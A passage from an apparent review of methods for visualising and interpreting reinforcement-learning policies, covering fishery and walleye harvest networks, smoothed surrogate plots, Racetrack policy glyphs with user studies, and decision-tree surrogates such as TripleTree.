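and the correlation over the whole grid is exactly zero. A correlation on the grid must therefore come from the plotted function. It could still come mostly from very small or very large values of $X$ that the fishery seldom reaches, since the sweep gives them as much weight as the common ones. Computing it again with $X$ limited to its own typical window would settle that.

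The sign of the correlation is harder to explain. The fleet catches less $Y$ when $X$ is plentiful, but the model's equations seem to imply the opposite, and the paper gives no reason. The predator needs $X + 1.1Y$ to stay above 1, so the fleet should leave more $Y$ when $X$ is scarce. Competition has the same effect. Without predators, the growth of $Y$ is $Y(1-Y) - 0.1XY$, which is greatest at $Y = (1 - 0.1X)/2$. That is 0.485 when $X$ is 0.3 and 0.46 when $X$ is 0.8, so a larger $X$ calls for leaving slightly less $Y$. These are rough arguments about one year at a time, and they may miss something the network found over two centuries. It's also possible that a large $X$ usually came with a small $Y$ during training, and the network learned to treat one as a sign of the other. Plotting over a grid keeps correlations between the variables from distorting the plot, but doesn't remove their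 effect on what the network learned.

Hening and Tran (2019), in *Harvesting and seeding of stochastic populations*, give some outside support for thresholds that move. They computed the best strategies for populations that a manager can both harvest and restock. In their numerical experiments, the best strategy for a single species always had fixed thresholds, but with two competing species, the thresholds for one depended on the density of the other. Their model runs in continuous time and discounts later income, so it isn't the same problem. Their result makes the general finding of Montealegre-Mora and colleagues more believable, but it doesn't show whether this network moved its thresholds in the right direction.

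### The plotted policy is a smoothed copy

The main figure plots a smooth surrogate fitted to the network, rather than the network itself, because the network's output was noisy.

They used Gaussian process regression, which predicts the value at a new state from the values at known states and gives similar states similar predictions. For two states $s$ and $s'$, the similarity is

$$k(s,s') = \exp\left(-\frac{|s-s'|^2}{2\ell^2}\right),$$

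where the length scale $\ell$ sets how far the resemblance reaches. The prediction at $s$ is

$$\hat{M}(s) = \mathbf{k}(s)^{\top}(\mathbf{K} + \nu \mathbf{I})^{-1}\,\mathbf{m}.$$

Here $\mathbf{m}$ lists the network's outputs at the known states, $\mathbf{K}$ holds the similarities among those states, and $\mathbf{k}(s)$ holds their similarities to $s$. The noise level $\nu$ controls how much the method smooths out differences between neighbouring outputs. The known states came from three $51 \times 5 \times 5$ grids, each sweeping one stock while the other two stayed in their windows. None of the grids included states with two stocks outside their windows, such as a year with little $X$ and little $Z$.

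Montealegre-Mora and colleagues report $\ell = 10$ and $\nu = 0.1$ and describe both as arbitrary choices. These values are strange for a cube with sides of length 1, whose opposite corners are only 1.73 apart. With $\ell = 10$, the similarity between those corners is 0.985, so the method would treat all states as nearly identical. By a rough calculation for the grid that sweeps $X$, fixed settings of this kind would keep about nine-tenths of any linear trend in $X$ and less than a hundredth of any curvature. The smoothed policy would be almost a tilted plane, with no visible threshold.

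That can't be what happened, because the published smoothed curve for a one-species fishery bends down and then up. Scikit-learn, the software library used, probably adjusted the settings to fit the data, since by default it treats such settings as starting values. If so, the final values and the amount of smoothing behind the published figure are unknown.

Any smoothing of this kind rounds off the corner where fishing begins. We need that corner to distinguish a moving threshold from a halved catch, so the smoothed figure is least reliable where the authors' interpretation most depends on sharp detail. Broad patterns should survive better, because a colour gradient across the whole panel or a correlation over the whole sweep rests on hundreds of points. Smoothing is more likely to weaken such a pattern than to create it.

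Smoothing can also make accidental behaviour look deliberate, as it did in the one-species fishery. There the network controlled fishing of a stock that was also hunted by a fixed number of predators, and the researchers evaluated it at 101 stock sizes. It mostly reproduced constant escapement, which they expected to be the best rule or close to it, though they couldn't prove this. At some very low stock sizes, however, the raw policy set heavy fishing. Smoothing turned those points into a steady trend in which, below some level, the fraction caught rose as the stock shrank. Someone who saw only the smoothed curve would think that wiping out a failing stock was part of the network's strategy.

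The paper attributes the heavy fishing to early training, when the stock often collapsed. If a collapse is coming anyway, catching the last fish adds to the reward. After a few rounds of training, collapses became very rare, so the network got almost no further training at low stocks and the heavy fishing there was never corrected. This is plausible and matches the earlier finding by Lapeyrolerie and colleagues that the policy strays from the best rule at stock sizes it rarely meets. But a network can also return large values at such sizes by chance. Training several networks from different random starting weights would help to distinguish the two explanations, since the incentive to catch the last fish would push all of them towards heavy fishing, whereas chance effects would differ between networks. The paper treats the problem as minor because a band with no fishing lies just below the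 threshold, and a stock would have to fall through that band before it reached the sizes where the policy fishes heavily.

For the three-species fishery, an appendix plots the raw network in the same layout as the main figure. The authors describe the raw version as noisier and draw their conclusions from the smoothed one. Some of the noise may come from PPO, which trains a policy that draws each action at random from a distribution. Smoothing recovers something close to the average action if the plotted outputs were single draws, but it changes the policy if they were already averages, because the roughness is then part of the learned function.

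The raw outputs could confirm the colour gradient without any smoothing. The grid that sweeps $X$ contains 255 combinations of $X$ and $Y$, each with five values of $Z$. If the fleet catches more of $X$ at the highest $Z$ than at the lowest in nearly all the combinations where it fishes, the gradient comes from the network's policy rather than from the smoothing.

Montealegre-Mora and colleagues went further than most by using the surrogate to manage the fishery, as well as plotting it, and comparing its results with the network's. Both did better than the classical rules, and the surrogate's episodes varied slightly less in length than the network's. The main figure therefore accurately shows a policy that works, even if nobody knows how closely that policy resembles the network's.

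### Rewards and near-extinctions

The authors compared the strategies on four fisheries of increasing difficulty, with 100 test episodes for each:

| Fishery | Species fished | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| One species | $X$ | Network matches constant escapement; constant mortality is considerably worse |
| Three species | $X$ | All strategies do about equally well |
| Three species | $X$ and $Y$ | Network best, then constant mortality, then constant escapement |
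| Three species, growth of $X$ declining | $X$ and $Y$ | Same order |

The policy in the figure comes from the last of these. Near-extinctions there often ended episodes early under the two classical rules but rarely under the network, and they tended to come earliest with constant escapement. Under every strategy, the predator was usually the species that collapsed. Lowering the constant mortality rates to 80% of their tuned values prevented most collapses but reduced the catch considerably.

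Single-species theory would have predicted that constant escapement copes better with the declining growth rate, because its best level, $K/2$, doesn't depend on $r$, while the best mortality rate, $r/2$, falls by half. Constant escapement did worse, probably because of the predator. It removes all prey above a fixed level, so a good year for the prey leaves no extra food for the predator. Constant mortality removes a fixed fraction of the prey, so the predator also benefits from a good year.

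This also helps explain why the network's catch depends on $Z$. A near-extinction in year 100 incurs a penalty of only 1 unit, while whole episodes earn up to about 50. The larger loss comes from the episode ending, because the fleet loses a century of fishing. Without that rule, a smaller $Z$ would leave more fish to catch. So the policy catches less when $Z$ is small because the simulation ends the episode if the predator gets too scarce, and a network trained without this rule might well show the opposite colour gradient.

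### One episode, and what it adds

Montealegre-Mora and colleagues also plot a single episode under the smoothed policy, with the stocks in one panel and the fishing in another. Towards the end, $Z$ declines, the policy cuts fishing on both $X$ and $Y$, and this helps $Z$ grow. They describe this pattern as common in their simulations.

The episode alone can't show that the policy responded to $Z$, because the stocks of $X$ and $Y$ were also changing, and even constant escapement cuts the catch when they fall. The grid can show this because it varies $Z$ while holding $X$ and $Y$ fixed. But only the episode shows that $Z$ declines during a run and that the catch falls with it. An early response to such a decline is useful because the predator recovers slowly. If the fleet leaves 0.6 of each prey species, the predator grows by 2.6% a year and takes about 27 years to double. Even with 0.8 of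 each, doubling takes more than 10 years.

The network doesn't observe the growth rate of $X$, which complicates the explanation. $X$ grows more slowly in the second half of an episode, and $Z$ may well be lower then because it has less to eat. A network that can't see the year could therefore learn to fish less at low $Z$ partly because low $Z$ is a sign that $X$ is growing slowly. The colour gradient would look the same with or without this effect. The version of the fishery with a constant growth rate could separate the two explanations, since low $Z$ isn't a sign of slower growth there. The paper reports the rewards for that version but not the shape of its policy.

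They checked how far the advantage in reward depends on the parameters. They drew 100 random sets of all the parameters at each of five noise levels, then retrained the network and retuned constant escapement for each set. The network still earned more reward. However, constant escapement was the weaker of the two classical rules in this fishery, and the test didn't include the stronger one. The test also compared only rewards, although the 500 retrained networks could have shown whether the colour gradient and the puzzling anti-correlation turn up every time or are specific to one training run.

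The most direct test of this reading would be to turn it into a rule. One could write the escapement level for $X$ as $E_X = a + bY + cZ$, write a similar formula for $Y$, and tune the six numbers in the same simulation. If that rule did as well as the network, the figure would show what matters about the policy. If it did much worse, the network would be doing something the figure doesn't show. Montealegre-Mora and colleagues didn't try this, but a later study of walleye, *Using machine learning to inform harvest control rule design* (2024), compares networks with optimised rules of a fixed shape.

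## A walleye fishery: different curves, equal yields

Managers rarely know the full state of a fishery, so a policy often has to work with only some of the system's variables. Montealegre-Mora, Boettiger and colleagues (2024), in *Using machine learning to inform harvest control rule design in complex fishery settings*, trained networks to set the fishing rate for simulated walleye, a freshwater game fish, from one or two survey readings. They published a revised version in 2025. Its scores are on a different scale, so each comparison below uses only one version.

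### Twenty age classes, two readings

Walleye populations in the lakes of Alberta, Canada, had collapsed by the mid-1990s. In *Unveiling the recovery dynamics of walleye after the invisible collapse*, Cahill, Walters and colleagues (2021) fitted population models to monitoring data and found that stocks in 33 of 55 lakes recovered partly because an exceptionally large number of young fish joined them between 1998 and 2002.

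The simulation includes such bursts. Each year it calculates the expected number of young fish from the spawning stock and multiplies it by a random factor. In most years that factor comes from a log-normal distribution, but with a probability of 2.5% it lies between 10 and 30. A large year class (an exceptional number of fish born in the same year) therefore occurs about once every 40 years, or about 25 times in a 1,000-year episode.

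The state consists of 20 numbers, $N_1$ to $N_{20}$, which count the fish of each age. The policy never receives them. A simulated net survey reduces them to a biomass $B$ and a mean weight $\bar{w}$:

$$B = \sum_{a=1}^{20} v_a W_a N_a, \qquad \bar{w} = \frac{B}{\sum_{a=1}^{20} v_a N_a}.$$

Here $W_a$ is the weight of a fish of age $a$, and $v_a$ measures how easily the net catches it. One network sets the fishing rate from biomass alone, $F = f(B)$, and another uses both readings, $F = f(B, \bar{w})$.

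A plot of fishing rate against biomass, with colour showing mean weight, shows the second network's entire policy. But each point on the plot stands for many different populations. Suppose the net catches all fish equally well. A hundred fish of 1 kg give a biomass of 100 kg and a mean weight of 1 kg, and so do 50 fish of 0.5 kg together with 50 of 1.5 kg, so the network has to set the same rate for both populations. The biomass-only network also can't distinguish either population from 200 fish of 0.5 kg.

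Leaving a variable out of the network's inputs is different from leaving it out of the plot. In the three-species fishery, each panel omitted a stock that the network used, so anyone with the trained network could redraw the figure with that stock on an axis. When the network itself lacks a variable, the plotted curves show no vertical spread, however much that variable matters, and redrawing the figure can't reveal its effect. The omission shows up only as lost reward, and measuring that loss requires training another policy with more inputs, as Montealegre-Mora and colleagues did with mean weight.

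The networks also have no memory of past years, and this year's two readings don't determine how the stock will develop. A manager who remembered a burst of young fish six years ago would have information that neither network has.

### The rules and what they aim for

The study compares the networks with simpler rules for three goals. The first is total yield, the weight of all fish caught. The second is risk-averse and raises each year's catch to the power 0.6, which favours steady fishing. For example, two years with a catch of 1 score 2 in total, while a catch of 2 followed by a year with none scores 1.52. The third is trophy fishing, which counts only old fish (those above age 10 in the 2024 version).

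The simplest alternative to the networks is a constant fishing rate. A precautionary rule closes the fishery below a biomass $x_1$, raises the fishing rate linearly between $x_1$ and a second biomass $x_2$, and holds it at $y_2$ above $x_2$. Canadian guidelines recommend default values for $x_1$, $x_2$ and $y_2$. The researchers also tuned these values for each goal, using a search that simulated 200 episodes per setting. They gave the networks three hidden layers, partly so that a network could reproduce the precautionary rule if it was best.

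In the policy figure, each rule that uses only biomass appears as a single curve. The two-input network appears as several lines, each for one mean weight, coloured from violet for light fish to green for heavy fish.

### Why different curves can earn the same yield

In the 2025 version, three rules with very different shapes produced average total yields of 252.8, 250.3 and 249.5, a range of 1.3%. In the 2024 version, for example, the tuned precautionary rule and the biomass-only network both stopped fishing below a biomass of about 0.5, in the model's units. The two-input network had a threshold only when the fish were light, so it would keep fishing a small stock of heavy fish that the other two rules would not fish.

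For a single stock in constant conditions, constant escapement and constant mortality give the same long-run catch at their best settings, and so do many other curves. If the stock grows by $rB(1-B/K)$ a year, the long-run catch is at its maximum under any curve that sets the fraction caught at $r/2$ when $B = K/2$ and brings the stock back to that point after a disturbance. The curve can be flat, steep or stepped everywhere else.

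A stock that settles slightly above or below the size that maximizes yield still gives nearly the maximum, because the yield curve is flat near its peak. At a fraction $x$ of $K$, the stock gives $4x(1-x)$ of the maximum yield, which is 99% at $x = 0.45$ and 96% at $x = 0.4$. Hilborn (2010), in *Pretty Good Yield and exploited fishes*, found that sustainable yields of at least 80% of the maximum are generally available when the stock is between 20% and 50% of its unfished size.

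Random shocks move the stock around, so more of the curve affects the catch. Even so, a large difference between curves can have a modest effect. In the 2024 version, the default precautionary rule for total yield levelled off at a fishing rate of 0.07, while the tuned rule rose to 0.80, yet the default rule yielded 81% as much. Some shapes do worse, and the constant rate yielded only 68% as much as the tuned rule.

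If a policy without a threshold yields just as much as one with it, the threshold may only be a result of chance in training, because the objective doesn't favor either policy. Someone who saw only one of the three near-equal policies could easily mistake its threshold for something the network had learned about walleye. As in the one-species fishery, training several networks would show which features of the curve recur. A test that takes less computation is to edit the policy, for example by removing the threshold, and simulate the fishery again. If the yield doesn't fall, the threshold doesn't need an explanation in terms of yield.

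### How close is equal?

The 2024 version gives these average scores over 500 episodes, with standard deviations after the ± sign:

| Rule | Total yield | Risk-averse | Trophy fishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant rate | 71.7 ± 17.7 | 173.8 ± 26.2 | 35.3 ± 7.6 |
| Default precautionary | 85.6 ± 18.4 | 94.6 ± 23.1 | 38.2 ± 7.3 |
| Tuned precautionary | 105.7 ± 22.3 | 189.4 ± 27.5 | 39.2 ± 8.4 |
| Network, biomass only | 98.3 ± 17.7 | 189.8 ± 25.8 | 36.1 ± 6.9 |
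| Network, biomass and weight | 95.8 ± 19.2 | 135.0 ± 17.6 | 78.7 ± 14.0 |

(The published table has the two precautionary rules the other way round. That must be a slip, since the accompanying text names the tuned rule as the best for total yield and the tuning could have chosen the default values.)

The paper treats rules within one standard deviation of the best as comparable. That is a loose test, because the standard deviation measures how much results vary between episodes through luck. The uncertainty of an average over 500 episodes is smaller by a factor of $\sqrt{500}$, about 22. For total yield, the tuned rule's lead of 7.4 over the biomass-only network is nearly six times the uncertainty of the difference, so the lead is real, even though luck would often obscure it in a single episode. The three scores in the 2025 version are much closer together. If their standard deviations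 are about a fifth of the average, as in this table, chance could easily produce a gap of 3.3 between scores near 250.

In the risk-averse column, the two-input network scored far below the biomass-only network, although it could have matched it by ignoring mean weight. Its training must therefore have stopped short of the best policy, which may explain some of its shape. *Reinforcement Learning Informs Harvest Control Rule Design in Complex Fishery Settings*, a project briefing from the Quantitative Fisheries Center, lists among its key findings that mean weight does not help with this goal. The 2024 scores weaken that conclusion because they show only that this training procedure failed to benefit from mean weight.

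Two of the biomass-only rules also suggest that scores on the risk-averse goal are somewhat insensitive to the curve's shape. The constant rate, a flat line, scored only 8% less than the tuned precautionary rule, which climbs steadily up to a biomass of 2.61. Some shapes still do much worse, since the default precautionary rule, which closes the fishery below a biomass of 1.16, scored only half as much as the tuned one.

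Policies can also agree on every action yet differ in which inputs most affect their output. In *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, Gross, Betten and Spieker (2025) trained 100 networks to drive a simulated taxi by imitating the same expert. They checked every state the taxi could reach and found that 82 of the networks behaved identically when the task was to complete five jobs. Yet some of these networks were more sensitive to the fuel level than to the taxi's horizontal position, while others were more sensitive to the position.

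A plot of visited states would look the same for all 82 networks. But when Gross and colleagues tested five of them on seven jobs instead of five, one always succeeded, another succeeded 94% of the time, and two never did. The longer task led to new states, where the networks chose different actions. A plot that included those states could have shown the difference in advance.

### Why the trophy policy fishes less when there are more fish

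For trophy fishing, mean weight made a large difference. The two-input network averaged 126.9 in the 2025 version, compared with 96.4 for the best of the other rules. But its plot is hard to understand. The lines for light and heavy fish lie far apart, and at high biomass the fishing rate falls as biomass rises, whereas under every precautionary rule it rises or stays level.

From the plot alone, this could be a training fault, like the heavy fishing of nearly extinct stocks in the one-species fishery. It could also lie in a part of the plot that the fishery never reaches, since the paper doesn't specify which combinations of biomass and mean weight it evaluates.

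The explanation begins with the fact that the fleet can't choose which fish to catch. In the 2024 version, the share of the full fishing rate that applies to fish of age $a$ is

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-(a-5)/0.5}},$$

which is 2% at age 3, 50% at age 5 and 98% at age 7. Walleye thus become easy to catch several years before they count as trophies. If the fleet took 10% of a year class every year from age 6 to age 10, about 40% of those fish would be gone before any of them were worth anything.

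It's better not to fish a large year class until it has grown. Biomass alone is a poor guide to whether it has, because many young fish can weigh as much as fewer old ones. Mean weight helps because it drops when a large year class enters the population and rises again as those fish grow. A very high biomass is probably further evidence for waiting, since the stock is likely to be largest before the fleet starts fishing the new year class.

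### What the time series added

Montealegre-Mora and colleagues plotted the policy's behavior over part of one episode, with dotted lines marking the years when large year classes appeared. They also plotted the average response across 500 simulations of 30 years, each starting with a large year class followed by ordinary years. On average, the two-input policy fished hard about 8 to 15 years after the large year class, when its fish were reaching a valuable age.

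Montealegre-Mora and colleagues note that their co-author Carl Walters found in 1969 that fishing in pulses is best when the fleet can't avoid killing fish of all ages. This agreement makes it more likely that the odd shape reflects a good strategy rather than a fault in the network.

Starting every simulation with the same event made the delay easy to see. In an ordinary episode, a second large year class can arrive while the first is still growing, so the two responses overlap. However, averaging blends short pulses that begin in different years into one long, low pulse. After the main pulse, the average fishing rate settled slightly below the best constant rate, but the single episode showed that the policy could be alternating between small bursts of fishing and complete closures rather than fishing steadily at a moderate rate.

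The policy plot alone couldn't have shown the delay, because the network contains no rule about waiting eight years. It sets each year's fishing rate using only that year's survey readings of biomass and mean weight, and the wait comes from the time the fish take to grow. In a lake where walleye grew more slowly, the same network should lead to later fishing, although the policy plot would not change. The time series show when the fleet fishes but not which reading triggers it, since biomass and mean weight both change as a year class ages. Drawing the average 30-year response as a path across the policy plot would show the order in which the fishery passes through the violet and green lines, and whether it ever reaches the part where fishing falls as biomass rises.

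## Driving policies: showing more variables at once, and testing the display on users

In the fishery and pension cases, the researchers interpreted their own plots, and nobody checked whether other people would draw the right conclusions from them. A group based at Saarland University has tested this twice, using policies that drive a car around a grid.

### Four numbers on a flat map

Racetrack is a driving game that AI researchers use as a standard test problem. The track is a grid whose cells are each free road, wall, start or goal. The car has a position $(x, y)$ and a velocity $(v_x, v_y)$, so its state is four whole numbers. At each step the policy changes each component of the velocity by $-1$, 0 or 1, which gives nine possible actions. The road is slippery, so an action sometimes has no effect and the car keeps its old velocity.

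Position takes up both axes of a map, leaving none for velocity. Velocity matters because even when braking as hard as it can, a car moving at 5 cells per step covers another $4+3+2+1 = 10$ cells before it stops. A track called Maze has 606 free cells and allows velocities from $-5$ to 5 in each direction, which gives $606 \times 121 = 73{,}326$ states. A map for one fixed velocity is a slice that shows one in 121 of them.

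*Glyph-Based Visual Analysis of Q-Learning Based Action Policy Ensembles on Racetrack* (Groß, Klauck and colleagues, 2022) describes a tool that puts a small symbol, or glyph, in each cell to show what the policy does there. Users pick velocities from a small grid in the corner of the screen. If they pick several, each cell holds a symbol for each velocity, and the symbol's position in the cell shows which velocity it stands for. With all 121 velocities selected, the picture covers every state on the Maze map, but a full-HD screen has only about 28 pixels for each symbol, a patch roughly five pixels wide. Users therefore have to zoom in on a sharp corner or a narrow passage, so they need some idea of where trouble is likely. Computing time is less of a limit, since the tool evaluated ten policies in all those states in 3.2 seconds.

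The network also receives eleven distances to the walls and the goal. The plot can omit them without losing information because the car's position determines them all on a fixed track. On a different track, the same position and velocity could lead to a different action.

### Symbols for nine values

These policies come from deep Q-learning. For each of the nine actions, the network estimates a Q-value, which is the total discounted reward if the car takes that action now and follows the policy afterwards. The car takes the action with the highest Q-value.

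The simplest symbol, Chosen Action, is a raindrop whose tip points in the direction of acceleration. Each direction has its own colour, and black means no acceleration. The symbol gives a quick overview but doesn't show whether another action had almost the same value.

A symbol called Directional Aggregation tries to add this by combining all nine accelerations into one arrow,

$$\vec{d} = \frac{1}{9}\sum_{i=1}^{9} \omega_i\, \vec{a}_i,$$

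where $\vec{a}_i$ is the acceleration for action $i$ and $\omega_i$ is its Q-value divided by 100 and cut off at $-1$ and 1. A longer drop should mean a clearer decision. But suppose there is an obstacle straight ahead, and the network gives a weight of 0.8 to each forward diagonal, $-1$ to straight ahead and 0 to everything else. The sideways parts cancel and the forward parts add up to $0.8 + 0.8 - 1 = 0.6$, so the drop points straight at the obstacle, which is the action with the lowest value of all.

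The Q-Glyph avoids this problem by drawing the nine values separately. Eight spikes around a circle represent the eight directions, and a ring in the middle represents no acceleration. Spikes point outwards for positive values and inwards for negative ones, and their length and colour show the size of the value. A grid pattern marks the chosen action.

The scale is still a compromise. Rewards lie between $-100$ and 100, and so should the Q-values, but some of the networks' estimates fell below $-1{,}500$. By default, the tool draws anything below $-100$ as $-100$, which keeps the other values readable but hides how wrong those estimates are. The other setting divides every value by the largest absolute value, so a single estimate of $-1{,}500$ shrinks a value of 100 to a fifteenth of the full length and makes good actions hard to tell apart.

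### Stacks and single runs

The track is flat, so the tool uses height to stack symbols from several policies in each cell. In one example on Maze, with the velocity at zero, Groß and colleagues compared the final policy with one saved after 70% of the training episodes. In several cells near the bottom of the track, the earlier policy started the car towards the goal, but the final policy left it standing still. A car that is at rest and doesn't accelerate will be in the same state one step later, so it will never leave. One slice is therefore enough to prove that the final policy fails from those cells.

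On a track with several goals, two policies that differed only in their random seed had different faults. One drove to the goal in the upper left even when another was closer. The other usually headed for the nearest goal but stood still in some cells.

Clicking on a symbol starts a simulated run from that state. The tool draws the path with arrows for velocity and acceleration, and a Q-Glyph above each state. This shows how one decision leads to the next, but because the road is slippery, a crash in a single run may be bad luck. The group's earlier tool, *TraceVis*, uses many runs from each starting state and shows the probability of a crash by the colour and height of each cell. Using many runs reduces the effect of luck, but a crash probability doesn't show which action was at fault.

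### What twenty users could do

The group tested the 2022 tool on 20 people who already knew about action policies and how to train neural networks. The participants received a manual and spent one to two hours with the tool.

| Task | Result |
|---|---|
| Judge single policies and find weak or dangerous regions (multiple choice) | 84% correct |
| Say which of several given regions got worse with more training | 80% correct |
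| Find such regions without suggestions | 95% correct |
| Pick the best of nine discount factors and give reasons | 43% chose 0.95 and 38% chose 0.99, both good options |
| Find where policies with different seeds differ in quality | All users did well, according to the paper |
| Rate the symbols (7 questions) and the tool's usability (5 questions) from 1 to 5 | Mostly positive, with the most difficulty in reading stacks |

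Asked which symbol they preferred, 55% chose Chosen Action and 30%, mainly the more experienced users, chose the Q-Glyph. (The figures of 43% and 38% can't be shares of 20 people, since each person counts for 5%. They would fit 9 and 8 out of 21 answers.)

The ratings measure ease of use and opinion, while the other tasks measure understanding, because users could answer incorrectly. Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, argue that researchers often rely on ratings alone, which show what users think of an explanation but not whether it works.

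People's ratings of how well they understand an agent can differ greatly from how well they actually understand it. Towers, Du and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, gave 100 people four kinds of explanation of agents playing Ms. Pac-Man and asked which of four goals each agent was pursuing. They were right 53% of the time with videos of the agent in similar situations, but 28.7% of the time with a sentence describing the agent's next action, close to the 25% expected from guessing. They rated their understanding almost the same for both, at 3.56 and 3.50 out of 5. None of these explanations was a plot over state variables, but the result is a good reason not to treat the Racetrack ratings as evidence of understanding.

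The scores in the Racetrack study are better evidence, but the study had no comparison group. Experts might also have scored 84% without the tool, after watching a few simulated runs, so the study shows that people can do these tasks with the tool, but not that the tool helps.

Some of the tasks also test little more than whether users can read the symbols. A harder test is to ask users to predict the policy's next action. Gyevnar and Towers point out that this doesn't work if the explanation already contains the action, as these symbols do. Hiding some velocities could avoid this problem. Users could see the maps for a car at rest and a car moving at 2, then predict what the policy does at 1. Their mistakes would show how well they can infer the policy's actions in states that a slice leaves out.

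### Too many cars to map

In *Visual Analysis of Action Policy Behavior* (2025), Gros, Groß and colleagues added other cars to Racetrack, along with ice, sand and broken road. The number of states grows exponentially with the number of cars. Maze's 73,326 states would become about 16 trillion if three other cars could each be in any of its 606 cells. That is too many to draw a symbol for each, and a slice would have to fix the position of every other car.

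The group therefore started from simulated runs and kept only the critical states. They measured criticality by $D$, the number of steps until the car would collide with another if both kept their current velocities. $D = 0$ is a crash, and the display includes values up to 3. At each position on the map, a symbol with four rings shows how many critical states the runs contained there, with crashes in the centre and a ring for each larger $D$.

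The omitted variables appear in a second plot, which gives each variable its own vertical axis and draws each critical state as a line across the axes. These include the car's velocity, the number of other cars in view, the distance to the wall and whether a crash followed. Users can select a range on any axis to filter the states on the map.

This selection has some limitations. The rings show counts, so a busy junction can look worse than a quiet corner only because more runs pass through it. Dividing by the number of visits would fix that. The definition also assumes constant velocity, but other cars turn at random at junctions, so a car about to turn into the policy's path may not count as a danger until it turns. Walls count only at $D = 0$, so driving much too fast towards a wall does not show up in the outer rings.

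### A second study, with a control group

The group tested the traffic display on 68 students. Half used the full tool, and the other half saw the simulated runs without the overview, velocities, actions or any marking of critical states.

In the first part, the students had 20 minutes to classify situations, for example as an avoidable accident, an accident caused by noise (such as a slide on ice), or a near miss that ended well by luck. The tool group did better on all but one question, but none of the differences was statistically significant (p-values ranged from 0.08 to 1.00). With 34 people in each group, a difference on one question would have to be about 24 percentage points to reach significance at the usual threshold, so the study could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

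The categories may also have been hard to apply. The paper introduces seven situations but plots results for six. It also labels one example an unavoidable accident in the caption, but in the text it labels the same example an accident caused by noise. Both labels could be right, since a slide on ice can put the car in a position where it can't avoid an accident.

In the second part, the students had 30 minutes to find an example of each of the seven categories and explain their choices, and two experts judged the answers. The tool group gave about 15% more correct answers. It also accurately explained 90% of its correct answers, a 22% improvement on the other group. Both effects were significant at the 99% level.

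This is good evidence that the tool helps people find and explain critical situations. But the advantage may come largely from faster searching, because the tool marks those situations in red and can filter for them, while the control group had to work out which ones were critical. When both groups looked at the same situation, which is closer to a test of understanding, Gros and colleagues couldn't show a clear benefit.

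### Boxes instead of points

The traffic display shows where a policy has trouble but gives no overview of its actions across the state space. *TRIPLETREE* (Bewley and Lawry, 2020) shows the actions and groups similar states into boxes so that there is less to draw.

They record an agent's states, actions and rewards and fit a decision tree to them. The tree is a surrogate. It splits the state space in two at a threshold on one variable, such as a speed of 0.024, then splits the parts again. To choose a cut, the method looks for the largest fall in variation,

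$$Q = I - \frac{n_0 I_0 + n_1 I_1}{n},$$

where $I$ measures how much the actions vary among the $n$ states in a box, and $I_0$ and $I_1$ measure the same for the $n_0$ and $n_1$ states on either side of the cut. An ordinary tree uses only the action. TripleTree adds similar scores for the value (the discounted reward the agent went on to collect) and for the change in the state over the next step. Each finished box then has an average for all three, so one set of boxes can produce a map of actions, a map of values and a field of arrows that shows where the system goes next.

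Bewley and Lawry first tried this on a car on a straight road with a wall at each end, where position and speed are the only variables. The agents followed optimal policies the researchers had computed directly. In one version, the car earned a reward for speed but nothing for crashing into the right wall. The action map had an isolated region where the car accelerated towards that wall. A crash was unavoidable in those states, so the best option was to collect the reward for speed first. This resembles the heavy fishing of a nearly extinct stock in the one-species fishery, except that here the strange behaviour is known to be optimal. Colouring the boxes by value helps to explain it, since values are low where the car is close to crashing into a low-reward wall.

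### Eight variables on two axes

With two variables, the boxes are rectangles that fit together without overlapping. Bewley and Lawry also applied the method to a neural network that lands a simulated spacecraft. The spacecraft's state has eight variables: two for position, two for velocity, one for angle, one for rate of rotation, and two for whether each leg touches the ground. They fitted a tree with 450 boxes to 100,000 observations.

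Drawn on two axes, these boxes overlap, because boxes that differ only in, say, vertical speed cover the same part of the page. The method cuts the page into small rectangles and colours each one by a weighted average of the boxes above it. The weight is the estimated number of observations that a box contributes to the rectangle,

$$w = n \times \frac{\text{width of rectangle}}{\text{width of box}} \times \frac{\text{height of rectangle}}{\text{height of box}}.$$

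Suppose one box has 300 observations and is twice as wide as the rectangle and equally tall, while another has 50 observations and matches the rectangle exactly. Their weights are 150 and 50. If the main engine is off in the larger box ($-1$) and at full power in the smaller one ($1$), the average is $-0.5$, which is the setting in neither box. The weights are also accurate only if observations are spread evenly within each box. If most of the 300 lie in the half outside the rectangle, the larger box gets too much weight.

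Bewley and Lawry call these pictures partial dependence plots, but the plots average over the observations at each place, and the omitted variables can differ from place to place. For example, their plot shows the main engine firing less at high altitude, which could be a response to the altitude or to a vertical speed that is typical there. A slice avoids the overlaps by fixing the other six variables. The tool can also let those variables vary within a chosen range, which gives a plot between the two kinds.

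The plots revealed a fault. The landing task is symmetrical, but the craft earned more reward when it approached from the left. From the right, it took a wider path, sometimes missed the landing zone and had to shuffle along the ground. Bewley and Lawry examined this further with paths they built from the tree's average changes. A more direct check would be to give the network a state and its mirror image, since a symmetrical policy would fire the side engine equally hard in opposite directions.

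### What the tree's errors add

The tree's errors show how far to trust the boxes. For the lander, the errors in action, value and predicted change stayed well above zero, and change seemed the hardest to predict. The method can also colour each box by the variation inside it. High variation in the action means that the box groups together states in which the network does different things. Low variation is reassuring only if the box contains enough observations, so it helps to check the map of data density too.

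Some errors come from the shape of the boxes. The diagonal boundaries in the double integrator would become staircases, and a gradual change would become a series of jumps. The lander plots show hard thresholds for the main engine at a vertical speed of zero and at a certain height. The network may switch sharply there, but a tree would also produce a threshold if the throttle rose smoothly and steeply. Plotting the network's own output across the threshold would show which is happening.

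Another way to test a surrogate is to let it control the system, as Montealegre-Mora and colleagues did with their smoothed fishing policy. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026) reports that a tree fitted to a lunar-lander network scored 236, against 262 for the network. For a simulated running robot, the tree scored 5,023 and the network 8,898.

However, a tree can score well even if it often chooses different actions from the network. In *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (2025), a tree for the video game RoadRunner slightly outscored its network while agreeing with it only 54.7% of the time. For Ms. Pac-Man, a simpler surrogate agreed with its network 82.9% of the time but played noticeably worse. Agreement and score can differ because a few wrong actions can end a game, while many others make no difference.

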